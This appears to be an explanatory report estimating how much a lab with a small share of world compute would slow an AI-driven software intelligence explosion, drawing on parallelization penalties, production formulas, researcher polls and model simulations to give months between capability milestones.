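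Greenblatt seems right about the experiment, but the history is weaker evidence than it appears. The three advances were unusually large, and large effects are the easiest to see in small tests. Greenblatt grants that the modern forms of these techniques probably came from bigger experiments, and that the methods labs now keep secret may be harder to predict from small runs. Josephson adds that labs' idea of "small" has changed, and that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are very large by the standards of a few years ago. If most advances help more at larger scale, past progress may also have depended on labs moving to ever larger scales, and a takeoff on a fixed number of chips would run into diminishing returns sooner.

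How much a small compute share slows a lab depends almost entirely on how large its experiments need to be. If an hour on one chip is enough, each copy in the middle case could run more than one experiment an hour around the clock, and a 10% share would hardly be a handicap. If each experiment needs a hundred chips for a week, the lab can run 24,000 a month for its 470,000 copies, so most copies have to wait. If only Llama-sized runs can be trusted, the lab can run 13 a month.

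The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model is a middle case. Josephson classes its most important innovations as compute-dependent. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, about an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours and on weaker chips. A lab with 10% of world compute could do well over a hundred runs of that size a month. V3 is evidence that a developer with relatively few chips can use advances that need scale, but we can't tell from the final run how much compute it took to find them.

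### How far researchers think compute would stretch

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

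They disagreed about how much more the AIs could learn from the same compute. The table gives their estimates of how much each improvement would speed up the experimental part of a project, and how much faster AI would progress overall, based on the shortest period each of them considered.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments where possible | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
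| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 1.5–2× | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 20× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" | 10× |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 3× |

Every overall figure is a small fraction of 900, so all five expected limited compute to cancel most of the gain from extra labor. They were more hopeful about small experiments than large ones, because small experiments tend to be limited by the time it takes to write code, and researchers usually fix bugs at small scale before they start a large run. Compute would place almost no limit on some improvements, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, and the search for better prompts and scaffolding. Other improvements would still be limited by compute because they may work only on large models. One researcher gave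 the example of training with human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

The interviewers chose five people from their own professional networks and interviewed them before AI agents could do much research. The scenario also assumed more compute than a software-only takeoff would have, since the companies' compute kept growing and the copies had their own chips.

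Using compute more efficiently doesn't automatically bring a small lab closer to the rate of progress calculated from the world's total compute. If AIs made every experiment need a fifth as much compute, a lab with 20% of the world's chips could run as many experiments as all the world's chips could before, but a lab with all the chips could run five times as many as that. The ratio changes only when the larger lab runs out of experiments worth running, or when research shifts to work that needs few chips, such as scaffolding.

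### Does compute put a ceiling on progress?

If labor and compute are complements, adding researchers can speed up research on a fixed stock of chips only up to a limit. Tom Davidson, who co-authored Forethought's earlier report, examined this objection to a software-only takeoff in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). He used the same type of formula as the AI Futures Model, but without the discounts and with equal weights on labor and compute, which gives a maximum speed of 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

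Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply a maximum of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed. Critics at Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum of about 6 times today's speed. With a maximum that low, and with ideas becoming harder to find, an intelligence explosion would stop almost as soon as it started.

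Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually observe the ratio of labor to capital varying about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one, and that gain alone would reach the manufacturing ceiling. Firms also reorganize over time to make better use of plentiful labor, and fast-thinking AIs might do that in weeks. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32, and it has little effect until labor has grown a thousandfold or more.

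For a lab with few chips, the most important reply is that the scarce input is experiments, and better software reduces the compute each one needs. A lab that doubles its algorithms' efficiency can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability on the same hardware. Skeptics answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the frontier moves up too. Davidson responds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, since training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

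Greenblatt objects to the formula itself because it treats labor and compute symmetrically. If ρ were −0.4, a company with today's staff and an abacus would speed up only several-fold on receiving modern chips, which is absurd. Historical data supports a more realistic version of the argument. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, while the number of people doing frontier research has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were strong complements, labor would now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would have almost no value, yet labs keep buying them. Davidson accepted this as evidence that ρ is above −0.2. The evidence is weaker if the formula uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of total compute, because that number has changed little. Whitfill and Wu also found complements when they used near-frontier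 experiments.

Davidson's final estimate is a 10 to 40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The range is wide because little is known about ρ, which determines how soon the ceiling on speed starts to matter. The effect of a lab's compute share on that ceiling doesn't depend on ρ. In Davidson's formula, the maximum speed is proportional to compute, so assuming a lab has all the world's chips when it has a fifth of them overstates its ceiling fivefold, whether the ceiling is 6 or 100. With the AI Futures Model's discount on compute, the overstatement is 2.8-fold.

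Some delays don't depend on how many chips a lab has. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and a training run takes time however many AI copies are waiting for it. The more of a takeoff's length comes from these delays, the less a small compute share lengthens it.

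## Why does cutting compute fivefold slow research less than fivefold?

A lab with a fifth of the world's chips should improve its software more than a fifth as fast as a lab with all of them, because the last AI copies a lab adds contribute much less than the first. How much less is one of the main unknowns in estimating how much a small share of compute slows progress.

### Stepping on toes

Economists call this problem "stepping on toes". In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, explains it by comparing research with manufacturing. If a company doubles its workers, machines and land, it can make at least twice as many goods, because the second set can repeat what the first set does. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, since two copies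 of a blueprint are worth no more than one. In his view, more researchers speed up progress only if a lab can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

Some tasks also have to wait for others. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they won't double the factory's output in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

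In Jones's law of innovation, the exponent λ on research labor represents this parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If λ is 0.5, they do only 41% more, and a lab must quadruple its staff to double its useful work. The penalty also means that a lab with λ at 0.5 that loses four fifths of its researchers still does 45% as much useful work as before.

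Forecasters have used values from about 0.4 to 0.75, mostly on thin evidence:

- *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. This value describes research across the whole economy and not AI research in particular.
- Davidson used 0.7 in a 2023 model of AI takeoff. Greenblatt's rule for weighing the number of copies against their speed uses the same figure.
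- Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion uses 0.6. Davidson, its lead author, describes the paper's inputs as a mix of evidence and guesswork.
- The AI Futures Project uses about 0.5 for coding labor. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecasters acknowledge that only some of their parameter values rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.
- One forecaster uses 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty in circulation, and believes that it comes from studies of software engineering.

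Historical data can't easily narrow this range, because how fast software improved as labs hired more people depends both on λ and on the difficulty exponent β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) shows that when research effort and technology both grow steadily, the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β. If software has grown exactly as fast as research labor, for example, λ and β could both be 1 or both be 0.5. A lab gets the full benefit of every extra researcher if λ is 1, but wastes much of their effort if λ is 0.5.

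A forecast can depend heavily on λ, which nobody has measured. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's 2023 model delays full automation by five years under the best-guess settings and by two years under the aggressive ones, though hardly anyone would defend a value as low as 0.1.

### Greenblatt's calculation

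Greenblatt combined the penalty with the cost of losing experiments while discussing whether export controls on chips would slow AI research. His formula is Cobb-Douglas and gives equal weight to labor and experiment compute:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Suppose people do the research and the lab's compute falls to a fifth. The staff stays the same, so the labor term doesn't change. The compute term falls by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2, and Greenblatt expects progress to be about half as fast.

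If AIs do all the research, the lab also loses four fifths of its researchers, though the remaining copies think as fast and as well as before. Greenblatt sets λ at 0.5, so a fivefold cut in copies reduces useful labor about 2.2-fold. Labor has a weight of only 0.5 in the formula, so this slows progress by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5. Multiplying by the 2.2-fold slowdown from the cut in experiment compute gives a total slowdown of about 3.3.

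The same result comes from adding the exponents:

θ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75

This sum, θ, is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, so a 1% cut in a lab's total research compute reduces its research effort by about 0.75%. For larger cuts, a lab with a share s of world compute improves its software (1/s)^θ times more slowly than a lab with all of it and equally good software.

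| Slowdown of software progress | 30% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, same staff (θ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Automated researchers (θ = 0.75) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Proportional to compute (θ = 1) | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |

If a lab with all the world's chips would take a month to make a software improvement, a lab with 10% of them would take five and a half months. It would take ten if research slowed in proportion to compute. The table covers only software and leaves out the effect of smaller training runs.

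Greenblatt rounds the 3.3 up to 3.5, which corresponds to a θ of 0.78. He expects experiments to matter more once AIs do all the research, and he thinks a lab with less compute might have to run somewhat slower or less capable copies.

It helps to rewrite the formula with w for the weight on experiment compute:

θ = 1 − (1 − w) × (1 − λ)

In Greenblatt's case this exponent is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a fivefold cut in compute slows research about 3.3-fold. If λ were 1, meaning no parallelization penalty, the slowdown would be fivefold whatever weight experiments have. In an automated lab, the whole difference between 3.3-fold and fivefold therefore comes from the larger lab losing more of its labor to that penalty.

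### Why automation makes compute matter more

Greenblatt's estimate rises from about 2 to about 3.5 mainly because an automated lab loses researchers along with experiments. Experiments may also become a tighter constraint when AIs write the code. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (2025) considered this in *Takeoff Forecast*, their estimate of takeoff speed for *AI 2027*. They imagined a company that gives its most important team 20% of its compute. If people write the code, giving that team all the compute would make its project only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often be idle while the team prepared its next experiment. If AIs write the code almost instantly, the team can start each experiment as soon as the last one ends, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the extra compute to make the project about five times faster.

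The exponent on compute for that project rises from about 0.25 to 1. The example overstates the effect on the company as a whole, because the other teams would have no chips while the favored team used them. But it supports Greenblatt's guess that the weight on experiments rises above 0.5. If the weight rose to 0.7 with λ still at 0.5, θ would be 0.85, and a lab with a 20% share would progress 3.9 times more slowly than one with all the world's compute.

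### The polls behind the exponents

Greenblatt also derived the slowdown from the numbers behind *AI 2027* and again got 3.3. This version uses exponents of 0.43 for compute and 0.32 for parallel labor. Both come from Kokotajlo and Lifland, though only the compute exponent is based on a survey.

To estimate it, they asked what would happen if digital copies that worked 30 times as fast replaced all of a company's researchers. The chips would run at the same speed as before, so each copy would have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of its own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to judge how much this would hurt:

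| Poll | Speed with 10 times the compute | Speed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 185 respondents | Median between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the high end | Not reported |
| Slack, 6 AI safety researchers | Median 1.18 times | Median 0.6 times |

They suspected that frontier AI research needs more compute than the respondents' own work, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They then extrapolated from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one, and estimated that research would run at about 22% of its previous speed per hour of the copies' working time. Copies that work 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency speed up progress about sevenfold. Since 7 is about 30^0.57, the exponent on compute is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43.

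The exponent for parallel labor came from a brainstorm. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a shortage of experiments would hold back research, and listed ways in which 30 times as many researchers could ease it. The extra researchers could watch experiments as they ran and stop the unpromising ones, put much more thought into designing each test, or work on theory and other topics that need few chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that these changes would make progress three times faster, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. Three is about 30^0.32, so the exponent is 0.32.

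The two exponents add up to 0.75, the same θ as in Greenblatt's simpler version. Both versions rely on the judgment of a few forecasters who know each other's work, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation. Across the 90% interval for parallel labor, θ would range from 0.55 to 0.96, and the slowdown at a 20% share would range from 2.4-fold to 4.7-fold.

Six people answered the poll question about losing compute, and their estimates ranged from a fivefold slowdown to none. The median answer was that research would run at 0.6 times its original speed with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.22. Lowering that answer to 0.4 nearly doubles the exponent, to 0.40. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this adjustment speculation and the polls better than nothing. The respondents were also judging a tenfold change in compute in ordinary research with human colleagues. A takeoff would multiply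 research labor by hundreds or thousands, and nobody can learn much about that from working in today's labs.

A single exponent doesn't fit the answers either. The Slack group thought that ten times more compute would help much less than a tenfold cut would hurt, as one would expect if labor and compute are complements. Going from a 10% share to all the world's chips is the tenfold increase that the Slack group was asked about. Taken at face value, the two polls suggest that a lab run by people would go 1.2 to 2 times faster with the world's compute than with a tenth of it. The exponent of 0.43 gives 2.7, so the polls suggest a smaller penalty for a 10% share than Greenblatt's numbers do. It is unclear whether this carries over to automated labs, where the extra chips would also run more researchers.

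The brainstormed threefold gain from parallel labor may also be too high. When Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar list of all the ways superhuman AI researchers could help and multiplied their guesses together, they got a 417-fold speedup. They rejected this as implausible and settled on 25-fold, relying mostly on surveys. If the threefold gain is too high, θ is below 0.75 and a small share of compute slows research less.

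### What raises or lowers θ

The table shows how changing one of Greenblatt's assumptions affects the slowdown at a 20% share. The last row uses the assumptions in Forethought's paper instead.

| Assumption | θ | Slowdown at a 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's values (w = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| Harsher penalty on parallel labor (λ = 0.4) | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| Weaker penalty on parallel labor (λ = 0.7) | 0.85 | 3.9 |
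| No penalty (λ = 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Experiments matter less (w = 0.3) | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| Experiments matter more (w = 0.7) | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| Forethought: penalty of 0.6 on labor and experiments together | 0.60 | 2.6 |

Greenblatt applies the penalty only to the number of copies, whereas Forethought first combines labor and compute and then applies a λ of 0.6 to the total. In Forethought's formula, running many experiments at once therefore also brings diminishing returns. If the copies and the experiment compute both fall fivefold, so does the combined input, and the slowdown is 5^0.6. The AI Futures Model also discounts experiment compute, with a θ between 0.5 and 0.65 once AIs do all the coding.

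Forethought's penalty seems right for a lab that responds to a small share of compute by running fewer experiments, and Greenblatt's formula is closer for a lab that has to shrink experiments that only work at large scale. Labs do some of both. Values of θ between 0.6 and 0.85 cover most of the published assumptions. In that range, software progress is 2.1 to 2.8 times slower at a 30% share than with all the world's compute, 2.6 to 3.9 times slower at 20%, and 4 to 7 times slower at 10%.

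Greenblatt also considered whether θ would be lower if research depended heavily on data from outside the lab, which wouldn't shrink along with the lab's chips. He doubts this makes much difference, because a lab with more compute can run more AIs and assign more of them to gather data, so the data would also arrive faster.

### Would AI copies work together better than people?

The values of λ come from human research or from guesses based on it, and AI copies may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and background information, whereas people need years of education and then time to settle into a new job. Copies can also share code and experiment logs directly. Anthropic has already built "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents so that a project can use more compute at once. Trammell thinks switching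 from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work in parallel.

But copies also resemble one another too much. If every copy has the same blind spots, a thousand of them may keep finding the same few ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In their estimate for superhuman researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that this lack of diversity slows research to between about 25% and 95% of its speed otherwise, a range they call a wild guess. Trammell expects the problem to shrink eventually, because developers can alter neural networks far more easily than human brains and could deliberately train a varied team.

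Better coordination would speed up both large and small labs, but labs with more copies would gain more. In the middle case for the number of researchers, a lab with 20% of world compute has 940,000 copies and a lab with all of it has 4.7 million. If better coordination raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7, Greenblatt's formula implies that the smaller lab would speed up 4.0-fold and the larger one 4.6-fold. The slowdown from having a 20% share would therefore grow from 3.3-fold to 3.9-fold, and it would reach fivefold if the copies coordinated perfectly. So a forecaster who expects AI researchers to cooperate unusually well should expect a faster takeoff, but also a larger slowdown when replacing world compute with one lab's share.

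All these calculations assume that λ stays the same however many researchers a lab has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a lab would first divide up the work that is easiest to do in parallel, leaving less of it for each further group of researchers. Trammell argues that at any moment a lab can use only a limited number of researchers productively. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise that limit, but building them is itself research and takes time.

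A limit on how many AI copies a lab can use at once would reduce the slowdown from having a small share of compute. Suppose a lab's tools let it use at most a million. The lab with all the world's chips could not use 3.7 million of its 4.7 million copies, while the lab with a 20% share could use all 940,000 of its own. The smaller lab's main disadvantage would be having less compute for experiments, and Greenblatt's formula would give a slowdown of about 2.3x instead of 3.3x. If better tools later raised the limit to 5 million, the larger lab could use all its copies and the slowdown would return to 3.3x.

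Trammell says the relevant parameter has "barely been studied" and proposes an experiment to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and the same amount of time. They could then see at what size the extra agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools let larger groups stay useful. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, which isn't possible with the historical data.

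## How much longer does each capability milestone take?

At equal software, a lab with a share s of world compute improves its software (1/s)^θ times more slowly than a lab with all of it, where θ is between 0.6 and 0.85 under most published assumptions. The time between capability milestones depends on that speed and on training time, because a lab reaches a milestone when it has trained a good enough model, and training one takes longer with fewer chips.

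### If a small share only slowed research

Leave training aside for a moment. Under the law of software progress, the time a lab takes to raise its software from one level to another is

time = ∫ (S^β ÷ R) × dS/S

Each small percentage gain takes time proportional to S^β ÷ R, and the integral adds up those times. At every level of software, the smaller lab has s^θ times the research effort of the larger one, so each gain takes it (1/s)^θ times as long. The same factor therefore applies to any interval of the takeoff. The factor doesn't depend on the difficulty exponent β, because both labs face the same difficulty at each level of software.

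Suppose a lab with all the world's chips doubles its software efficiency three times, and the doublings take four, three and two months as its AIs become better researchers. With θ at 0.75, a lab with 20% of the chips takes about 13, 10 and 7 months. Its doublings shorten in the same proportions, but together they take about 30 months instead of nine.

This argument assumes that two labs with equal software have equally good AIs, but the lab that trains on fewer chips has a weaker model and therefore weaker automated researchers. Milestones are defined by what a model can do, so the two labs have to be compared at equal capability.

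### Training takes time

Forecasters usually calculate effective compute as E = C × S, where C is all the compute a developer has spent on training so far. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes two earlier forecasting models that use this formula, Davidson's from 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE. The formula works tolerably well while chips and software both grow smoothly, but gives bad answers when a lab's compute suddenly falls tenfold.

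There are two ways to put such a cut into the formula. The first divides C by ten. Effective compute immediately falls tenfold, as if the lab had lost its best model and had to train a new one on the smaller budget. This exaggerates the slowdown, because the lab still has the model's weights and can keep training it. The second keeps C at its current value but makes it grow a tenth as fast from then on. Effective compute then keeps rising almost as fast as software does, because the formula applies each new algorithm's efficiency gain to every operation the lab has ever run. Software accounts for more than half of the growth in effective compute, so progress seems to slow by half at most. This understates the slowdown, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a training run that finished two years earlier.

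A better formula treats training as a flow:

dE/dt = T × S

T is the compute the lab uses for training per year. Better software makes each new operation worth more but doesn't change the value of past ones. Suppose a lab has used 100 units of compute at a software efficiency of 1, so E is 100, and its researchers then double the efficiency. Under the usual formula, E becomes 200 at once. Under the flow formula, the lab must use another 50 units, each now worth two, to reach 200. A lab that trains at 100 units a year needs six months to do this. With a tenth of the chips it would need five years, or somewhat less if its software kept improving.

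The flow formula still understates the smaller lab's delay, because it treats all training as one run that never restarts. Developers sometimes restart, for instance to change a model's architecture, and then have to build up E again from nothing, which takes a lab with a tenth of the chips far longer.

### The slowdown at equal capability

The flow formula gives the growth rate of capability, g, as T × S ÷ E. If capability grows more slowly than software, S ÷ E rises and so does g, and if it grows faster, both fall. On a fixed stock of chips, g therefore settles near the growth rate of software, which is R ÷ S^β.

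Setting the two rates equal gives S = g × E ÷ T. Putting this into the law of software progress removes S:

g^(1+β) = R × (T ÷ E)^β

Now compare two labs at the same E. Their AIs are equally capable, so the lab with share s has s^θ times the research effort, and it trains at s times the rate. The right-hand side is s^(θ+β) times as large, so g is smaller by the (1+β)th root of that. The time between any two capability levels is longer by the factor

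D = (1/s)^p, where p = (θ + β) ÷ (1 + β)

E has dropped out, so the factor is the same for every interval between milestones, as in the simpler case.

If β is 0, p equals θ and the smaller lab suffers only the research slowdown. Each software improvement is then no harder to find than the last, so the lab can make up for its smaller training runs by improving its software further. If β is very large, p approaches 1 and the slowdown is fully proportional to compute. Software then hardly improves, and capability rises only as fast as the lab can train. The table gives D for a lab with a 10% share.

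| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 10 |
| θ = 0.75 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 10 |
| θ = 0.85 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 10 |

Training makes the slowdown worse in every column but the first, and it matters most when θ is low.

β can be estimated from r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought's work on software explosions gives r a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If r is the ratio of λ to β, and λ is Forethought's 0.6, then β is 0.5 at the median and between about 0.17 and 1.5 across the range. With θ also at 0.6, a lab with a 10% share takes 5.4 times as long between milestones at the median, with a range of 4.5 to 6.9.

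A lab can't avoid the slowdown by dividing its chips differently between research and training. In the formula for g, research compute has the exponent θ and training compute has the exponent β, so the best split is θ to β however many chips the lab has. If θ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, a lab does best by putting 40% of the combined compute into training.

### What the simulations give

The derivation assumes that capability and software grow at the same rate, which is never quite true while software is accelerating, and that θ stays constant over a tenfold change in compute. Simulations with a modified AI Futures Model, in which a flow of training compute builds up capability, show how much these assumptions matter. They compare a project that freezes its compute on reaching a milestone with one that cuts its compute tenfold at the same moment and then freezes it. Both keep the same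 split of compute between experiments, automated researchers and training.

The project with less compute takes about 6 times as long to reach the next milestone in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. When the main parameters are held at their medians and only the timing of the cut varies, the factor stays between 5.2 and about 6, which is close enough to constant for the formula to be a fair summary. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median factor is about 5, probably because people still do much of the research then and a cut in chips doesn't reduce their number.

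Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody outside the labs can observe directly. The next largest source is how strongly research today responds to experiment compute, a figure that comes from polling AI researchers. So the simulated interval depends partly on the same kind of informal evidence as θ does.

A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute means p is about 0.78. In the AI Futures Model, θ is between 0.5 and 0.65 once AIs do all the coding, and with those values p is 0.78 if β is between about 0.6 and 1.25. The lower end of the interval, a 3.5-fold slowdown, is harder to reconcile with other published assumptions. Since p is never below θ, it requires θ to be at most 0.54. Greenblatt's θ is 0.75, which implies a slowdown of at least 5.6-fold at a 10% share.

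### Months between milestones

The next table applies these results to a takeoff that would take one year on the whole world's compute. The division of that year into six, four and two months only illustrates accelerating progress. The 10% column uses the simulated factors directly. The 20% and 30% columns are interpolated, assuming the same power p holds for smaller cuts in compute. Times are in months, rounded.

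| | World total | 30% share (interpolated) | 20% share (interpolated) | 10% share (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor D, median | 1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Slowdown factor D, 80% interval | | 1.9–3.0 | 2.4–4.3 | 3.5–8 |
| Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 6 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI to Artificial Superintelligence | 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
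| Whole takeoff, median | 12 | 31 | 42 | 72 |
| Whole takeoff, 80% interval | | 23–36 | 29–51 | 42–96 |

A takeoff that would take one year with all of the world's compute takes six years with a 10% share and about two and a half with 30%. The lab with 10% partly makes up for having less compute by training for longer. It spends six times as long on each step at a tenth of the rate, so it uses 60% as much training compute as a lab with all of the world's compute. Software that is about 1.7 times as efficient makes up the difference.

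The factor doesn't apply to time the larger lab spends waiting for experiments that must run one after another. If such waiting takes three of the twelve months, the lab with a 10% share needs 3 + 9 × 6 = 57 months instead of 72. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allows for unknown delays of this kind by giving every simulated takeoff a 25% chance of being held to a minimum of six months. This minimum narrows the differences between labs when takeoffs are fast and doesn't affect the slow ones in the right-hand columns.

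### Chips keep arriving

No leading lab will keep the same chips for six years, so the longest times in the table are not forecasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff in which the lab's compute doubles every six months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to compare ways of regulating the speed of AI development. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, and for the same compute it is ten times as high at the end of the period as at the start.

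If compute did not grow, a tenfold cut would slow this lab by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. That is a little below the simulated interval, since Gan's exponent of 0.5 has to account for training as well as research. If compute grows, Gan's equations imply a much smaller slowdown. A lab that lost 90% of its chips at the start but still doubled its remaining stock every six months would finish in 33 months instead of 18. With 20% of its chips left, it would take 28 months, and with 30%, 25 months.

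Compute growth also limits the delay, whatever the exponent. Gan points out that a lab that starts a year late can follow the original path exactly while using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime. Similarly, a lab that loses nine tenths of its chips will have as many as before the cut after 20 months, and can then follow the path it would have taken. The cut can therefore delay it by at most 20 months, and by less if it does useful research while it waits.

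The same limit applies to the one-year takeoff if a lab's chips grow 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did. A lab with a 10% share then needs 29 months to have as many chips as the whole world had at the start. Even if it made no progress before then, it could complete the takeoff in the next 12 months, so the limit is 41 months in total. The limit is 32 months at a 20% share and 27 at 30%, compared with 42 and 31 months if the number of chips stays fixed. At a small share, most of the progress would depend on new chips, so the takeoff would no longer be software-only.

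Larsen and Dean (2026) provide a rough check in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that a rule letting AI companies use at most 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of how a company might divide its compute, 64% goes to that purpose, so the rule would cut that share about 4.3-fold. A company whose compute doubles every six months would make up for the cut in just over 12 months, so the delay could hardly be much longer than their estimate.

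In the AI Futures Model, a takeoff can last much longer without new chips. With one forecaster's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. If the project keeps its existing chips and compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder is delayed only until March 2031, but the takeoff then lasts four years. If growth stops at the start of 2027 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and the takeoff lasts well over five years.

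### When compute is the only research input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes research depend even more on compute, by treating experiments as the only input. If compute grows steadily in their model, software efficiency eventually grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experiment compute. The length of task that AI can complete is a fixed power of effective compute, so its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

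They applied this to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On those projections, AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

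In this model, two labs whose compute grows at the same steady rate improve equally fast. The smaller lab reaches each milestone when its compute reaches the level the larger one had at that point, so a small share causes a constant lag instead of stretching the intervals between milestones. At the fourfold annual growth that OpenAI had in 2024 and 2025, a lab with a tenth of the compute would trail by 20 months at every milestone, which is also the limit that follows from Gan's model.

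This model doesn't produce a software-only takeoff when the number of chips is fixed, so there is no takeoff for a small share of compute to slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also considered adding human researchers as a second input. If the number of researchers grows as fast as compute, the result doesn't change. Automated researchers would meet that condition if a lab just ran more of them on more chips. But better software also makes them more capable and reduces the compute needed to run each one. The model leaves out this feedback.

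### A later start and a slower run

A small share of compute can also delay the first milestone, because a lab that trains on fewer chips has to wait for better software to make up for the shortfall. The slowdown factor D does not include this delay, because D applies only after the takeoff begins.

How long each milestone takes depends on how fast software improves. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times more efficient each year. For training, Forethought's estimate uses a doubling of efficiency every eight months.

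| Extra wait for the first milestone | 30% share | 20% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 12 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| Software efficiency doubles every 8 months | 14 months | 19 months | 27 months |

These figures assume that the smaller lab's software keeps up with everyone else's. This is reasonable for labs that compete closely, because techniques spread between companies through papers, products and departing staff. A lab that had to discover everything itself would wait much longer. If it had a 10% share and as many staff as the larger lab, all of them human, its software would improve 3.2 times more slowly under Greenblatt's formula, and the wait would be at least three times as long. A lab could shorten the wait by training for longer than its rivals, but that would tie up its chips.

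The wait matters only if training compute limits what a model can do, and there is good evidence that it has. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how training compute, release date and developer each affected a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. Between Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, and GPT-4.5, the best late one, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

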